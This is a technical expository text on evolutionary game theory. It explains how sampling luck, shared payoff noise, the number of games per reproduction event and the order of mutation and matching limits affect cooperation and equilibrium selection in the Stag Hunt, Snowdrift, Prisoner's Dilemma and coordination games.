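A learner and its role model might also have played each other, which is likely in a small group and nearly impossible in an infinite well-mixed population. Hauert and Miękisz (2018) compared the two cases in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, using a copying rule linear in the payoff difference. Under this rule, the number of partners doesn't matter as long as all partners are random.

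If one of the m partners is always the competitor, the number of partners does matter. When an A-player and a B-player compare payoffs, the A-player has earned b from their match and the B-player has earned c. Their other m − 1 matches bring in the usual expected payoffs. The average difference is

[(m − 1)(π_A − π_B) + b − c]/m

and for m of at least 2 the resting point moves from x* to

x* − (b − c) / [(m − 1)(a − b − c + d)]

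In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 6, 0, 3 and 1, the share of stag hunters above which stag hunting spreads becomes 1/4 + 3/(4(m − 1)), where m is the number of partners each player has. This threshold is 33% with ten partners and 40% with six. With one or two partners, stag hunting never spreads. In any game with m = 1, each player's whole payoff comes from the match with its competitor, so the strategy that does better in that match takes over.

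This effect is systematic rather than a result of luck, since it appears even under weak selection, where luck doesn't affect the direction of change. When a stag hunter meets its competitor, the competitor gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing, and both payoffs count when the two are compared. The formula gives the same threshold as Hilbe's model of random groups if the group consists of a player and its m partners.

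Luck and playing against one's competitor can have opposite effects on cooperation. In the donation game, luck slows the spread of defection, but playing against one's competitor speeds it up. Hauert and Miękisz show that it raises the cooperators' disadvantage from c to c + b/m. In the Snowdrift game with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, luck raises the share of cooperators above one third, but playing against one's competitor lowers it, and cooperation disappears with five or fewer partners.

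Hauert and Miękisz confirmed the shift in simulations of another Snowdrift game among 10,000 individuals with four partners each. Cooperators persisted at every cost-to-benefit ratio below 1 when all partners were random, but disappeared at ratios above 0.6 when competitors also played each other.

Whether competitors play each other affects how we interpret models of spatial structure. On a square lattice where individuals play and copy their four neighbours, competitors always play each other. Such a lattice seems to reduce cooperation in the Snowdrift game when cooperating is costly, if we compare it with the usual replicator equation. The apparent harm comes from a difference in who plays whom, because the lattice increases cooperation, whatever the cost of cooperating, relative to a well-mixed population in which competitors also play each other.

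They also simulated a population of a hundred in which learners almost always copied the more successful player. When each player had four partners, including the competitor, the share of cooperators fell in jumps as the cost rose, at ratios near 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A few matches can produce only a few total payoffs, so under such strong selection a small change in cost has no effect unless it changes which of two totals is larger.

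### Luck that everyone shares

In all these models, one stag hunter's bad match is independent of another's. But a drought or a price crash may hit everyone who uses a strategy at the same time. The strategy's average payoff then varies from one period to the next, however large the population is, and this variation can affect selection directly.

Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, explain the basic mechanism with a population that multiplies by a different factor in alternate periods. If the factors are 1 and 1.1, it grows by 10% over two periods. If they are 0.6 and 1.5, the average factor is the same, but the population shrinks by 10%, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which for small fluctuations is approximately

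average − variance/(2 × average)

They apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. A defector earns 4 against a cooperator, and its payoff against another defector alternates between 2 + σ and 2 − σ. These payoffs are added to a background fitness of 10. A rare cooperator among defectors therefore has a fitness of 11 in every period, while the defectors have 12 + σ and then 12 − σ. Over two periods, cooperators increase relative to defectors if 11 × 11 is greater than (12 + σ)(12 − σ), which requires σ to be above 4.8. Rare defectors can still invade a population of cooperators, because they hardly ever meet each other. So when σ is somewhat above 4.8, the two strategies coexist, even though defecting earns more on average against either kind of partner.

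Individual luck doesn't have this effect. If each pair of defectors received a separately drawn payoff with the same average, infinitely many defectors would earn the same total in every period. When fitness is proportional to payoff, their payoffs affect the strategy's growth only through that total.

For small payoff fluctuations, the effect of variance can be worked out directly. Let fitness be 1 plus the payoff, and let V_A and V_B be the variances over time of the two strategies' average payoffs. Averaging a strategy's relative fitness in the Moran process over many periods, with expected payoffs and variances of similar small size, gives

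dx/dt ≈ x(1 − x)[π_A − π_B + (1 − x)V_B − xV_A + (2x − 1)Cov]

where Cov is the covariance between the two average payoffs. Variance in a strategy's own payoff counts against it. When A is common and has a good period, it also raises the average fitness that its users have to beat, so it gains little. In a bad period the average falls too, but the gains and losses don't cancel.

Sabin Lessard and colleagues have developed the theory of such randomized games in finite populations. *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs* (2022) analyses groups of any size under a Moran process with continuing mutation, again with payoffs whose means and variances are of the same small order. The average share of cooperators rises when the variance of any defector payoff increases or the variance of any cooperator payoff decreases. The effect of a covariance between a cooperator's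 payoff and a defector's payoff depends on how many cooperators are in the groups that produce them.

The way payoffs translate into fitness also matters. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, use a fitness of exp(β × payoff) and add a random shock to the payoff matrix that everyone shares. Let V now be the variance of the payoff difference between the strategies. Under weak selection, their equation is

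dx/dt = βx(1 − x)[π_A − π_B + β(½ − x)V]

The last term favours whichever strategy is less common, which explains why shared noise tends to preserve both. It differs from the formula for linear fitness because exponential fitness rises more in a good period than it falls in an equally bad one, which offsets part of the penalty for variance.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.1, in which cooperators earn on average 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while defectors earn 8 and 0. The shock changes all payoffs in proportion. According to the equation, defectors always take over if the standard deviation of each payoff is less than about 3.9 times its average size. Between 3.9 and 4.5 times, the population either ends up all defecting or settles at a stable mixture, depending on where it starts. Above 4.5 times, only the mixture is stable, and it contains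 at least a third cooperators.

These fluctuations are very large. When the standard deviation is 4.5 times the average, the shock reverses the sign of every payoff in about 41% of periods, and in those periods cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting. The order of payoffs also changes in Stollmeier and Nagler's example, where mutual defection gives a lower payoff than being exploited in every second period. In both cases the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only on average. The results are a good reason not to replace a changing game with its average, but they don't show that ordinary variation in payoffs would sustain cooperation. Wang and colleagues note that fluctuations about as large as the average payoffs are enough to matter under strong selection.

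They also found that shared noise doesn't change the dynamics under pairwise comparison, where the learner considers only the difference between two payoffs, not each payoff relative to the population's average. When the difference is small, a lead raises the chance of being copied exactly as much as a deficit of the same size lowers it, so the variance term vanishes. Strong selection can still cause the levelling-off that affected the Stag Hunt.

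Whether shared noise can protect cooperation therefore depends on how strategies spread. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) studies large populations of imitators and finds that strict equilibria remain stable however large the shocks are. In a strict equilibrium, such as universal defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who switches strategy earns strictly less. Shocks in that model therefore cannot help a few cooperators establish themselves among defectors. Sufficiently large shocks can do so in the models of reproduction by Stollmeier and Nagler and by Wang and colleagues.

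## What changes when reproduction follows only a few games in the whole population?

In the models of the last section, everyone played before anyone revised a strategy. In 2006, Roca and colleagues asked what happens if most of the population has not played since the last birth. In their model, s random pairs play between births, and the same individual can play more than once. One individual then reproduces as in the Moran process, and all payoffs return to zero. Fitness equals the payoff an individual has earned since the last birth, so anyone who has not played in that time cannot reproduce. If s is infinite, this is the ordinary Moran process with β = 1.

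### One game per birth

Suppose that s = 1 and that a share x of a large population cooperates. Only three kinds of pair can form:

| Pair | Probability | Chance that a cooperator reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | x² | 1 |
| One of each | 2x(1 − x) | b/(b + c) |
| Two defectors | (1 − x)² | 0 |

The payoffs a and d have no effect because exactly one birth follows each game, however much the players earn. If two cooperators play, one of them reproduces, whether they earn 1 each or 1,000 each. Payoffs affect who reproduces only in a mixed pair.

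Let P be the overall chance that a cooperator reproduces, x² + 2x(1 − x)b/(b + c). The number of cooperators rises with probability (1 − x)P, when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls with probability x(1 − P). The difference is P − x, so cooperation spreads if cooperators have more than their share of the births. Per generation,

dx/dt = P − x = x(1 − x)(b − c)/(b + c)

This equation has no resting point between 0 and 1 unless b = c. Whichever strategy earns more in a mixed pair takes over, and in a social dilemma that is defection. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* derives the exact probabilities for a finite population and shows that if b < c, cooperators are more likely to decrease than to increase at every N, whatever a and d are. Hauert and Miękisz obtained the same equation, apart from the speed, for players whose only partner is their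 competitor.

In a Stag Hunt, for example, suppose a stag hunter earns 6 against another stag hunter and 1 against a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 5 against a stag hunter and 2 against another hare hunter. The two strategies then have equal expected payoffs when half the population hunts stag. With one game per birth, a pair of stag hunters leaves as many offspring as a pair of hare hunters, even though the stag hunters earn 12 in total and the hare hunters earn 4. These two kinds of pair are equally common, so their effects cancel out, but in a mixed pair the hare hunter reproduces five times out of six.

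The Harmony game shows the effect most clearly, because cooperating earns more against either kind of partner. With a = 1, b = 0.25, c = 0.75 and d = 0.01, the chance of a step up divided by the chance of a step down is

(1 + x)/(2 + x)

This ratio is 1/2 when cooperators are rare and 2/3 when they are common, so defection always has the advantage. With expected payoffs, the ratio would fall from 25 to 4/3 as cooperators became more common, but cooperation would always have the advantage.

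In a population of a hundred, the exact formula gives cooperation a 66% chance of winning if the population starts with one defector, 1.5% if it starts with ten, and about one in 11 billion if it starts with fifty. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues derive a large-population approximation in which each additional initial defector multiplies cooperation's chance by (b + c)/(2c), which is 2/3 here.

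### More games per birth

For larger s, the chance P is the average share of the batch's total payoff that goes to cooperators. Calculating it exactly requires adding up all the ways in which s pairs can form. It is much easier to find out whether a rare strategy can spread. A rare cooperator plays in a given batch with probability about 2s/N. If it plays, it earns b, its partner earns c, and the other 2s − 2 players earn d each. Its chance of reproducing therefore exceeds its 1/N chance of dying if

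b(2s − 1) > c + d(2s − 2)

Rare defectors spread among cooperators if c(2s − 1) > b + a(2s − 2). A lone defector must meet the same condition to have higher fitness than the cooperators in a population of 2s individuals who all play each other. So a rare strategy competes as if the population had only 2s members, whatever its actual size.

Roca and colleagues calculated fixation probabilities for Harmony and the Stag Hunt in populations of 100. For Snowdrift, they calculated the average time that a population of the same size spends at each number of cooperators before fixation. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* adds fixation probabilities for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the corresponding results for a very large population, using the payoffs from these two papers.

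| Game (a, b, c, d) | s infinite | Intermediate s | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony (1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.01) | cooperation takes over | outcome changes between s = 2 and s = 3 | defection takes over |
| Stag Hunt (1, 0.01, 0.8, 0.2) | cooperation spreads above 49% | above 65% at s = 10, above 81% at s = 5 | defection takes over |
| Snowdrift (1, 0.2, 1.8, 0.01) | mixture with 19% cooperators | 18% at s = 10, 12% at s = 6, no mixture at s = 5 | defection takes over |
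| Prisoner's Dilemma (1, 0, 1.2, 0.1) | a lone defector takes over 17% of the time | 23% at s = 5 | 50% |

In Harmony, the condition for rare cooperators to spread narrowly fails at s = 2, where its two sides are 0.75 and 0.77, and holds from s = 3. This agrees with the 2009 review, in which the outcome changed at two or three games in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With other payoffs, the change can require many more games. Rare defectors spread in a Harmony game as long as 2(s − 1)(a − c) is less than c − b, so if cooperating is only slightly better against a cooperator, defectors can still invade when dozens of games precede each birth.

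In the Stag Hunt, the effect persists at higher numbers of games per birth (s) than in Harmony. With one or two games per birth, hare hunting is the only attractor. With three, a population of stag hunters can resist hare hunters only while the hare hunters make up less than about 0.4% of it. Roca and colleagues had to raise s to about 100 to recover the result for expected payoffs, compared with about 10 in Harmony.

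In Snowdrift with a hundred individuals and s = 100, the population spent a long time near 19% cooperators from every starting mixture tried. With s = 10 the mixture contained fewer cooperators, and with s = 5 the population moved towards universal defection. The condition for rare cooperators to spread explains this, because it holds only when s is at least 6. Accordingly, the time to fixation is roughly proportional to N at s = 1 but grows exponentially with N when s is large.

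The strategy that eventually takes over a Snowdrift population can also change. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* finds that, with payoffs of 1, 0.35, 1.65 and 0, a population of a hundred nearly always ends up cooperating when s is large and defecting when s is small.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators already do badly with expected payoffs, and they do worse when reproduction follows only a few games. Ninety cooperators facing ten defectors win about one time in seven with expected payoffs, and about one time in 1,500 when reproduction follows each game (s = 1).

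The 2006 paper covers all twelve distinct types of symmetric game with two players and two strategies. In each type, a small s favoured the strategy that earns more in a mixed pair. The effect therefore works against cooperation in social dilemmas only because defectors earn more than the cooperators they meet. In a game with b > c, where the cooperator earns more in a mixed pair, it would favour cooperation.

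### Is the effective population just too small?

With s = 1 in a population of a hundred, only two individuals have any chance of reproducing. The results are partly an artefact of this small number, because the condition for a rare strategy shows that payoffs matter as they would among 2s individuals. But the results are more than noise, because random fluctuations would not consistently favour defection, and the equation for s = 1 favours it even in an infinite population.

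Roca and colleagues answered the objection by giving every individual a *background fitness* of sf/N per batch, whether or not it plays, so that everyone can reproduce. When f = 1, the game and the background contribute roughly equally to total fitness, whatever s and N are. In the Stag Hunt among a hundred individuals, f = 0.1 gave nearly the same fixation probabilities as no background fitness. With f = 1, the boundary moved less but still clearly, and with f of 10 or more, selection was almost random.

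For s = 1 we can work out what background fitness does. If two cooperators play, the total fitness in the population is 2a + f, and after a mixed pair it is b + c + f. Repeating the earlier calculation gives the replicator equation, up to a factor of 2 in speed, with these payoffs:

a′ = a/(2a + f), b′ = b/(b + c + f)

c′ = c/(b + c + f), d′ = d/(2d + f)

When f = 0, both a′ and d′ are 1/2, so the original a and d don't matter. When f is very large, all four denominators are nearly equal and the original game returns. In a large population with one game per birth, the outcomes for the payoffs in the table above are as follows:

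| Background f | Harmony | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | defection takes over | defection takes over |
| 0.1 | mixture with 41% cooperators | defection takes over |
| 1 | mixture with 73% cooperators | defection takes over |
| 10 | cooperation takes over | cooperation spreads above 66% |
| very large | cooperation takes over | cooperation spreads above 49% |

The reply therefore works well for the Stag Hunt, where hare hunting remains the only attractor until f is nearly 4, but less well for Harmony. There, a background of only 0.02 lets rare cooperators spread, because defectors who meet each other earn almost nothing and the background now allows others to reproduce instead.

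Fixation probabilities in a population of a hundred can hide coexistence. With f = 0.1, defectors still win from nearly every starting mixture, but only after a period of coexistence. In a population of a thousand, that period would last longer than anyone could realistically observe.

The near-random selection at f = 10 is also a result for a hundred individuals. A large background fitness makes selection weak, but a large enough population still responds to a small payoff difference. As f grows, the direction of that response approaches the one given by expected payoffs, consistent with Woelfing and Traulsen's result for weak selection. High background fitness therefore removes the effect unless the expected payoffs are nearly tied, while moderate background fitness does not remove it.

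### Why a larger population doesn't help

In an infinite population with fixed s, the share of cooperators follows a deterministic path because infinitely many births occur in each generation. This path depends on the average of a ratio, cooperators' payoff divided by the total payoff in the same batch, whereas the replicator equation and its adjusted version use average payoffs. The two calculations differ when the total payoff varies a lot from batch to batch, and this variation depends on s, not N.

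In *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulated a Stag Hunt with payoffs 6, 0, 5 and 1. With expected payoffs, the threshold for this game is one half. At s = 1, a population of a hundred reached full cooperation only if almost everyone cooperated at the start. A population of a thousand ended up defecting from every starting density. A larger population made the boundary between the two outcomes sharper but did not move it back towards one half. The pattern was similar when individuals with lower fitness were also more likely to die.

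If s grows with N, however slowly, the difference disappears. In the Stag Hunt from the table, the threshold for large s is about 0.49 + 1.6/s, or 0.503 for a hundred games and 0.489 for a thousand. A thousand games involve at most 0.2% of a population of one million, yet the results are very close to those for expected payoffs. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* describes a population as effectively well-mixed when s is much larger than N, but this condition is far stricter than necessary in a large population. Roca and colleagues say in their 2009 review that the value of s at which the outcome changes is unrelated to N.

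Playing few games per individual is therefore different from playing few games in total. If everyone in a large population plays one match before each birth, s is N/2, and reproduction in proportion to payoff follows expected payoffs closely. Luck can still reverse the direction of pairwise copying in that population. In Nowak's simulations with m = 1, a population of a thousand plays a thousand matches before anyone updates. He found that larger m makes no difference, but we can't infer from this what would happen if only a few pairs played.

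### The Ultimatum game

Before studying games with two strategies, two of the same researchers, Sánchez and Cuesta, had used infrequent play to explain fairness. In *Altruism may arise from individual selection* (2005), they simulated the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, here 100 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer, so a proposer should offer 1 unit. In experiments, people often offer half and frequently reject offers below 30%.

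Each simulated player has a threshold, which is both the amount it offers and the lowest offer it accepts. After every s games, the poorest player disappears and the richest leaves a copy, which inherits its wealth. The copy's threshold is one higher or one lower with probability 1/3 each. Even when all thresholds started at 1, they rose to values similar to human offers. In a population of a thousand, the average threshold fluctuated around 33 with s = 1 and approached 47 with s = 10,000. Sánchez and colleagues put the typical value at about 40%.

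Few games can't be the main reason for this rise, since more games between births led to higher thresholds. Page and Nowak had also found that thresholds evolve to 50% when everyone plays everyone and reproduces in proportion to payoff, provided that players offer what they would accept themselves. A simple count shows why higher thresholds can spread in that setting. Let y be the share of players with threshold 2 among players with threshold 1. Adding up what a player earns on average as proposer and as responder gives

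threshold 1: 100 − 98y

threshold 2: 98 + 2y

Players with threshold 2 earn more once they make up over 2% of the population (Sánchez and Cuesta give 3%), because everyone accepts their offers. The new type therefore needs luck only until it exceeds this small share.

In Sánchez and Cuesta's Ultimatum model, a new mutant inherits the wealth of the richest player, so it is unlikely to be the poorest. A player who proposes successfully a few times by chance can become the richest and leave copies, whatever its threshold earns on average. The 2009 review calls this an extremal dynamics that amplifies fluctuations, and Sánchez and Cuesta say they chose it to make the effects of fluctuations easier and faster to see. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) studies a similar rule, in which an individual with the largest payoff replaces one with the smallest, but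 uses average payoffs. In the Ultimatum model, wealth also carries over from one birth to the next, so earlier games still count even when s = 1.

The version with separate offers and acceptance thresholds is stronger evidence that the dynamics matter. Page and Nowak found that both values fall close to zero in this version. In Sánchez and Cuesta's simulation with a thousand players and s = 1,000, both rose from 1, and offers were usually above thresholds, although neither stabilized within 100 million games. But their model differs from Page and Nowak's in both the reproduction rule and the number of games, so the comparison does not show which difference keeps offers high. Sánchez and Cuesta expected other rules to give similar results as long as payoffs kept fluctuating. In the later work on two-strategy games, which used the less extreme Moran rule, cooperation was less successful when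 reproduction followed only a few games.

### When is a small s realistic?

In this model an individual lives for N births on average and takes part in 2s/N games per birth, so it plays about 2s games in its life. A small s means few games per lifetime, or per change of strategy if the model describes learning. A small s is plausible for rare, important encounters such as a fight over a territory.

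Roca and colleagues think social learning is the main application, because people may change their behaviour about as often as they interact. They also cite experiments in which biological evolution was fast. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* mentions strong predation and captive breeding, under which a new trait can spread in a few generations. But fast evolution alone is not evidence of small s, because a trait can spread that quickly even if each animal plays hundreds of games in its life, which puts s in the hundreds.

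Few games per lifetime are also not enough to produce the effect. Suppose that one pair plays at a time, but each player then reproduces with a small probability proportional to its payoff, so that some games lead to no births. If each offspring replaces a random individual, the average change in x per game is proportional to

x² · 2a(1 − x) + 2x(1 − x)[b(1 − x) − cx] − (1 − x)² · 2dx = 2x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

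This is the replicator equation, even though only two individuals have played. Two cooperators who earn a lot now leave more offspring than two defectors who earn little. The reversal in the Harmony game therefore depends on having exactly one birth after each batch of games.

Resetting payoffs matters too. If individuals kept their payoffs for life and reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, each birth would depend on games played by the whole population. In a large population, the resting points and their stability would then match those of the replicator equation, even with s = 1.

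Whether births follow individual games or fixed batches is a biological question. Argasinski and Broom (2018), in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*, model population growth by multiplying the rate of each type of event by the average number of births and deaths it causes. In such a model, a game that produces more offspring adds more births, as in the calculation above. They define background fitness as the births and deaths that result from all other activities, and measure its importance by the average number of background events between two games of the kind under study. Selection on that game becomes weak as this number grows. For most animals, any single type of encounter accounts for a small part of births and deaths, so a large background is the more natural assumption.

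The model fits better where a fixed number of places go to whoever has done best recently. If a breeding site becomes free and only the animals that have just fought nearby can claim it, one of them gets it however much the fight harmed them both. If people imitate only those whose results they have just seen, and someone is always imitated, a pair that did badly can attract as many followers as a pair that did well. The model fits these cases only if earlier successes count for little and most of the population has no chance of being chosen at that moment.

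## Why does the order of the limits change which equilibrium is selected?

A small number of games can also determine which of two conventions a population keeps in the long run. In the coordination game from the section on takeovers, an A-player earns 6 against A and 0 against B, while a B-player earns 5 against A and 3 against B. A is the efficient strategy, but B is risk-dominant and does better whenever more than a quarter of opponents play it.

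In the 1990s, economists asked which convention would prevail if players occasionally switched strategy by mistake. Two models with nearly the same rules produced opposite results. In one, the number of matches per update, m, went to infinity before the mutation rate μ went to zero, while in the other, m stayed finite as μ went to zero.

### Counting mutations

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), studied a finite population in which mutations never stop. In a simple version of their model, each period has three steps:

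1. Each player switches to the other strategy with probability μ.
2. Everyone plays everyone else, so each strategy earns its expected payoff.
3. All players adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff.

After step 3 the population is either all A or all B. With 20 players, i of whom play A, strategy A does better if 6(i − 1) > 5i + 3(19 − i), which requires i to be at least 16. Leaving all B therefore takes 16 mutations in the same period, while leaving all A takes only 5. When μ is small, the probabilities per period are

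all B → all A: 4,845 μ¹⁶

all A → all B: 15,504 μ⁵

The long-run odds of all A against all B are the ratio of the two, about 0.31μ¹¹. These odds go to zero with μ, so all B is the only *stochastically stable* state, meaning the only one where the population still spends a positive share of its time in the limit. The coefficients on the powers of μ don't affect this result, so it is enough to count the mutations needed to leave each state. The state that takes more mutations to leave is selected. In a population of size N, leaving all A takes roughly N/4 mutations and leaving all B takes roughly 3N/4, so the risk-dominant strategy, B, is selected.

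In the reduced chain used earlier, every change of convention took just one mutation. Here a lone mutant always fails, so a change depends on how many mutants must appear together. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the 25 simultaneous mutations needed to leave the all-A state occur about once in 10²⁷ periods.

### Two lucky mutants

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed how players are matched. In their model, players meet random partners and then compare the average payoffs that A-players and B-players actually earned.

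Suppose everybody plays B, two players mutate to A, and each player has one match. The two mutants meet each other with probability 1/(N − 1). If they do, they earn 6 each and everybody else earns 3, so the whole population adopts A, whatever its size. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs of mutants, so this happens with probability about Nμ²/2 per period.

A few B-mutants cannot displace a large population of A-players in the same way. B-players do best when they are all matched with A-players, and each then earns 5. If there are j B-players, j of the A-players then earn nothing, and the A-players' average payoff is 6(N − 2j)/(N − j), which is below 5 only if j is greater than N/7. Lucky matching therefore lowers the number of mutations needed to leave all A from about N/4 to about N/7, and the number needed to leave all B from about 3N/4 to 2. As a result, the efficient strategy, A, is stochastically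 stable in a sufficiently large population.

The argument works for any finite m because two mutants meet in all m matches with probability 1/(N − 1)^m, and mutation counting depends only on whether that probability is above zero. Ellison and colleagues prove that, for rules like this one, the basins of attraction are the same for every finite m. A convention's basin is the set of states from which the population is certain to return to that convention without further mutations. In a population of 20, the basin of all B contains only the states with at most one A-player, whereas with expected payoffs it contains every state with up to 15 A-players.

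Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that the population in their model reaches the selected equilibrium relatively fast. With 100 players, one match each and a mutation rate of 1%, the population takes about 270 periods on average to leave the state where everyone plays B, and about 30 trillion to leave the state where everyone plays A.

### How large is sufficiently large?

Miękisz (2005), in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, noticed that the result fails in small populations. A single B mutant always meets an A-player and earns c, while the other N − 1 players average [a(N − 2) + b]/(N − 1). The mutant does better if

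N < (2a − c − b)/(a − c)

Leaving all A then takes one mutation and leaving all B still takes two, so the risk-dominant strategy is selected. For this game the threshold is (12 − 5 − 0)/(6 − 5) = 7. In a group of six, the mutant earns 5, which is more than the others' average of 24/5 = 4.8. In a group of eight, the mutant still earns 5, but the others average 36/7, or about 5.14. (N has to be even so that everyone has a partner.) If c were 5.9 instead of 5, the threshold would be 61, so quite a large group could still count as small.

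B stops being the only stable strategy when the population reaches seven, but A doesn't replace it immediately. With 8, 10 or 12 players, leaving either convention takes two mutations, and both keep a positive share of the time in the limit. Two A mutants succeed only if they are matched with each other, while two B mutants succeed only if they aren't, which is N − 2 times as likely. If each player has one match, the population therefore plays A for 1/(N − 1) of the time, or 14% with eight players and 9% with twelve. With 14 players, the outcome depends on how players break ties. The efficient strategy, A, becomes the only stable one at 16 players.

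### Many matches at a fixed mutation rate

With simultaneous revision the population has only two states between periods, so its long-run behaviour is easy to calculate without taking either limit. For 20 players, the share of time in all A is:

| Mutation rate μ | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 18% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 69% | 0.3% | practically 0 |
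| 0.01% | 99% | 96% | 3% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 78% | practically 0 |

With the mutation rate fixed, as in each row, increasing the number of matches m eventually brings the population to B, but with m fixed at any finite value, as in every column except the last, making mutation rarer eventually brings it to A. Kandori and colleagues' result describes the last column, where m is infinite. Robson and Vega-Redondo's describes the other columns as the mutation rate approaches zero, at rates far below those in the table.

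Ellison and colleagues prove that the rows behave this way in general. Suppose that the probabilities of moving between states depend continuously on average realized payoffs, at least near the expected payoffs. Then at a fixed mutation rate, the long-run distribution approaches the one for expected payoffs as m grows. If the expected-payoff process also doesn't cycle, a single large m makes the approximation hold at every date, not just in the long run.

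Copying the better strategy is a discontinuous rule, because everyone's choice flips when the two average payoffs cross. But the theorem needs continuity only at the expected payoffs, and these never tie exactly for *generic* payoffs, meaning all payoff matrices except a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. In the coordination game, a tie would require 4i = 3N + 3, which is impossible when N is even. The theorem therefore applies to this population as m goes to infinity with μ fixed. The disagreement arises only because Robson and Vega-Redondo send μ to zero first.

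### When the order makes no difference

To guarantee the same answer in either order, Ellison and colleagues add a condition on ratios. Let P_m(i → j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j in one period with m matches, and P_∞(i → j) the same probability with expected payoffs. They require that

P_m(i → j)/P_∞(i → j) → 1

for every pair of states, when μ goes to zero first and m then goes to infinity. (If both probabilities are zero, the ratio counts as 1.) It is not enough for the difference between the two probabilities to vanish, because long-run odds under rare mutation depend on how many times larger one tiny probability is than another.

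Copying the better strategy fails this test. Start with two A-players among 20, and let g be the chance that the A-players come out ahead. With ten matches they must meet each other in at least six, so g is 3.7 in a million. If they come out ahead, everyone adopts A, and the next period begins with 20 A-players unless someone mutates. With expected payoffs everyone adopts B, and the next period can begin with 20 A-players only if all 20 mutate, which has probability μ²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰ at a mutation rate of 1%. Starting the next period with 20 A-players is therefore about 10³⁴ times as likely with ten matches as with expected payoffs. This ratio grows without limit as μ falls, however many matches are played, because more matches make g smaller but never zero.

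Under smooth imitation, at least the transitions that matter remain possible when players receive expected payoffs. Under pairwise comparison with β = 0.1 and expected payoffs, a lone A-player among nine B-players has a 3.7% chance of taking over, so a takeover needs neither a lucky pairing nor a second mutation. Finite m changes the fixation probabilities slightly, but the change vanishes as m grows, so the long-run share of A, ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B), also converges.

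The Moran process passes for the same reason if every strategy present always has a chance of spreading. In this game that requires β below 1, because a lone A-player earns nothing and would otherwise have zero fitness. The guarantee also applies only when N and β are fixed. As β rises, pairwise comparison gets closer to always copying whoever earned more, and luck in single matches can then reverse the long-run prediction, as it did in the earlier Stag Hunt.

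### A tie that many matches cannot settle

Even at a fixed mutation rate, more matches can fail to help when there are exact ties. In an example by Ellison and colleagues, each match pairs two of three players at random, and the third gets nothing. Strategy 1 earns 3 against itself and 4 against strategy 2. Strategy 2 earns 2 against strategy 1 and 6 against itself, which makes it both efficient and risk-dominant. After m matches, everyone adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff, or strategy 2 if the averages are equal. Each player then mutates with probability μ.

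With one player of strategy 1 and two of strategy 2, a match has two possible outcomes:

| Who plays | Probability | Average for strategy 1 | Average for strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two players of strategy 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 6 |
| A mixed pair | 2/3 | 4 | 1 |

Both strategies have an expected payoff of 8/3, so when expected payoffs are used, the tie-breaking rule always applies and the population returns to strategy 2. When m is finite, strategy 1 can have the higher average payoff. By the central limit theorem, the probability of this approaches one half rather than zero as m grows, because the random difference between the averages shrinks but remains about equally likely to be positive or negative.

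In the other mixed state there is no tie, because the two players of strategy 1 expect 7/3 and the remaining player expects 4/3, so for large m strategy 1 nearly always wins. With expected payoffs, leaving either convention takes two mutations, and for small μ the population spends half its time in each. With large finite m, a single mutation has a one-half chance of moving the population out of strategy 2, while leaving strategy 1 still takes two mutations or a very unlikely draw. If m goes to infinity at a fixed small μ, the population spends nearly all of its time in strategy 1.

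Either of two small changes removes the discontinuity. One is to raise the payoff 4 to 4.01, which breaks the tie, so players can reliably tell which strategy is ahead when m is large enough. The other is to have players adopt strategy 1 when its lead exceeds a random threshold with a mean of zero. Players in a tied population would then choose each strategy half the time even when they compare expected payoffs. I see the example more as a warning about models with small whole-number payoffs, where exact ties are common, than as a likely feature of real populations.

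### When players revise one at a time

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, two A-mutants who happen to be matched with each other can lead the whole population to switch to A, because everyone revises at the same time. Miękisz compared this with a version in which one random player revises per period. After every player has had one match, the reviser adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff with probability 1 − μ and the other with probability μ. Two A-players who meet each other can now lead at most one player to switch. Everyone is rematched before the next revision, so the A-players again need a lucky match.

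Let u(i) be the probability that the reviser chooses A when there are i A-players. Apart from ties, the long-run odds of all A against all B are the product of

u(i)/(1 − u(i))

over all i from 1 to N − 1. In a population of 20, A-players come out ahead with probability 5% when there are two of them, 16% when there are three and under 1% when there are four. Multiplying many such odds gives a tiny number, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵/μ for very small μ. The μ in the denominator reflects the mutation count, since all A takes three mistakes to leave and all B takes two. The efficient strategy is thus still stochastically stable, but the population plays it most of the time only if μ is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. With simultaneous revision, a rate of 1% was low enough.

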